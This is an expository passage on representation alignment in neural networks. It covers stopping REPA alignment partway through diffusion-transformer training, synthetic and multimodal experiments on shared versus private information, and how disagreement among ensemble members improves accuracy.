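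HASTE adds a term to REPA that makes the generator copy the teacher's attention maps, which record how much each patch draws on every other. After 500,000 steps, SiT-XL/2 had an FID (lower is better) of 8.1 if both terms stayed on throughout and 5.3 if they stopped halfway. REPA alone, kept on throughout, reached 7.5, so the added term made the generator worse when it was never turned off.

Wang, Chen and colleagues found a similar benefit in a smaller generator. Stopping alignment after 250,000 of 400,000 steps improved FID by about 1.5 in each of two comparisons, which is close to what chance differences between runs could produce. In one of the generators that stopped early, the gap to the teacher's last layer had fallen to 0.44 by step 200,000 but was back up to 0.64 by the end of training. Although this generator had moved away from its teacher, its images were no worse than those of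 the generator that kept aligning throughout.

The best layer to align may also change during training. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) report this in *Where Should a Diffusion Transformer Meet Its Teacher?*, and they choose the layer by how well the two gradients agree. Their method is hard to reconcile with the fourteen short runs, in which alignment helped least where the gradients agreed most. However, Hu and colleagues were choosing among layers of the generator, while much of the variation in the short runs came from the choice of teacher layer.

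Developers have begun to use alignment for only part of training. The technical report *Motif-Video 2B* (2026) describes a video generator trained with REPA on images and low-resolution video, and without it at higher resolutions.

Results are less consistent for generators that work directly on pixels instead of compressed images. In *Persistence Forcing* (2026), aligning throughout training gave worse results than not aligning at all, and aligning for only the first 100 passes through the data gave the best. That method aligns only part of the representation, so it doesn't quite test ordinary REPA. *RouteREPA* (2026) reports that alignment suppresses information that a pixel-based generator needs to reconstruct images. Yet the generator in *PixelDiT* (2025) had an FID of 1.97 with REPA and 4.33 without it after 160 passes. The gap was wider after 80 passes, at 2.36 against 6.58, so some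 of the advantage disappeared with further training.

### Shared and private information

With DINOv2 as the teacher, it is hard to say exactly what the two networks should have in common. Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, built artificial data in which they could control this. Each example has two versions,

$$x_1=[x_r,\,x_{u_1}],\qquad x_2=[x_r,\,x_{u_2}],$$

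made of random bits. Both versions contain the shared bits $x_r$, and each has private bits that the other lacks. The label depends on eight bits, of which $U$ are private and the other $8-U$ are shared. The researchers trained a separate network on each version, after scrambling the second with a fixed nonlinear function, and compared the networks' hidden layers with CKA. They varied the depth of the second network from one layer to ten.

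When all eight relevant bits were shared, networks that agreed more were also more accurate. As $U$ rose, the typical correlation between agreement and accuracy fell towards zero, and above $U=3$ it was negative in some runs. Deeper networks were more accurate at every value of $U$, even where higher accuracy no longer came with more agreement.

A smaller example, adapted from one in the paper, shows why. Suppose two networks both see a shared bit, each also sees a private bit of its own, and the label is 1 if either private bit is 1. The shared bit doesn't help predict the label. The label is certain to be 1 when a network's private bit is 1, but when that bit is 0 both labels are equally likely, so the network can do no better than give each a probability of one half. Its average log loss is therefore 0.5 bits. If each network's hidden layer carries only its private bit, their agreement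 is zero because the two private bits are independent.

If the two hidden layers are forced to match, they can represent only the shared bit, so each network has to give every example the same 75% probability of label 1. Agreement goes from zero to perfect, but test error also increases, with the average penalty rising to 0.81 bits.

Fang, Zhang and Chan (2025), in *To Align or Not to Align*, ran this kind of experiment on the larger design. They trained the two networks together and added a contrastive term, with weight $\lambda$, that treats the two versions of an example as a matching pair. Raising $\lambda$ increased agreement by all three of their measures whatever the data, but the effect on accuracy depended on how many of the eight relevant bits were shared:

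| Relevant bits shared | Effect of stronger alignment on accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 or 2 | Falls steadily |
| 4 | Rises until $\lambda$ is about 0.4–0.6, then falls |
| 6 or 8 | Rises, then levels off |

Neither network started out better trained here, so the gains in the last row can't come from a better-trained teacher. This is probably the nearest thing to a test of agreement itself, but the agreement term still gives each network information about which of its input bits the other also receives. That information helps a network select which bits to use when all the relevant bits are shared, but is misleading when they are private. Sibling networks trained on identical inputs would not get this information.

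Real data are harder to sort into shared and private information. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues trained networks of different depths on several datasets that combine video, sound and text. For pictures of digits paired with recordings of people saying them, the correlation between agreement and accuracy was 0.94 for the pictures and 0.97 for the recordings. For MOSEI, a set of videos labelled by sentiment, every correlation was negative, from −0.15 to −0.37. Each figure comes from 30 networks, so a correlation weaker than about 0.36 could easily arise by chance, and the MOSEI results are better evidence of no link than of a negative one.

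The researchers also used the Wikipedia captions and language models from the original study by Huh and colleagues. They deleted random characters from the captions and replaced random pixels in the images with noise. When they damaged 5% of each, language models that agreed more with DINOv2 also predicted text better, but at 25% this correlation disappeared. The researchers describe this damage as increasing the private information. That seems doubtful, because deleting characters mainly destroys information that the caption shared with the image. The result may only show that agreement is harder to measure on damaged inputs.

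Fang and colleagues also tested forced alignment on real data. In a collection of television clips labelled for sarcasm, stronger alignment between pictures and sound raised accuracy from 54% to 62% for the picture network and from 58% to 66% for the sound network. They estimated that neither pictures nor sound contained much private information about the label, though much of the information emerged only from combining the two. On MOSEI, where the text contained more private information, the text network's accuracy rose and then fell slightly as $\lambda$ increased, as it had with four shared bits.

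### Ensembles

Sometimes disagreement is useful in itself. An ensemble works best when its members make different mistakes. If two networks make errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ on an input, the squared error of their average output is

$$\left(\frac{e_1+e_2}{2}\right)^2=\frac{e_1^2+e_2^2}{2}-\frac{(e_1-e_2)^2}{4}.$$

The first term on the right is the networks' average squared error, and the second is a quarter of their squared disagreement. For a given average squared error, the more the networks disagree, the more accurate their averaged prediction is.

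Suppose each network's errors average zero, with a mean square of 1, and every pair of networks has errors with correlation $r$. The average of $M$ networks then has a mean squared error of $r+(1-r)/M$:

| Correlation between errors, $r$ | Two networks | Ten networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

When the networks' errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging ten networks is hardly better than using one. Averaging a network with a worse one can reduce error more than averaging it with an equally good one, if the worse network's errors are less correlated with the first's. For example, if the first network has a mean squared error of 1 and the second has 1.4, but their errors are uncorrelated, their average has an error of $(1+1.4)/4=0.60$. Two networks that each have an error of 1, with a correlation of 0.5, average to 0.75.

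These formulas concern outputs, and networks with different hidden layers may still make the same mistakes. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) compared pairs of networks with increasingly different training, from a change of starting weights to a change of dataset. Pairs whose training differed more had a larger share of test images that only one network classified correctly, which gave an ensemble more mistakes to correct. But different training data can change a network's errors in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the representation.

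*Exploring new ways* (2023) changed the representation directly by training new networks so that a linear regression could not predict one of their hidden layers from a hidden layer of an existing network. This penalises agreement, which REPA rewards. Error consistency, which measures how far two networks are right and wrong on the same inputs, fell by only 3 to 7 percentage points, but that was enough to make the ensemble more accurate than one of independently trained networks.

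The thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports a clearer gain from penalising CKA between the members of an image ensemble. A linear classifier trained on these members' representations did substantially better on out-of-distribution images than one trained on those of an ordinary ensemble, whose members differ only by chance. But in language modelling, none of the many versions of the penalty beat an ordinary ensemble on out-of-distribution text, and neither did rewarding the members for giving different outputs.
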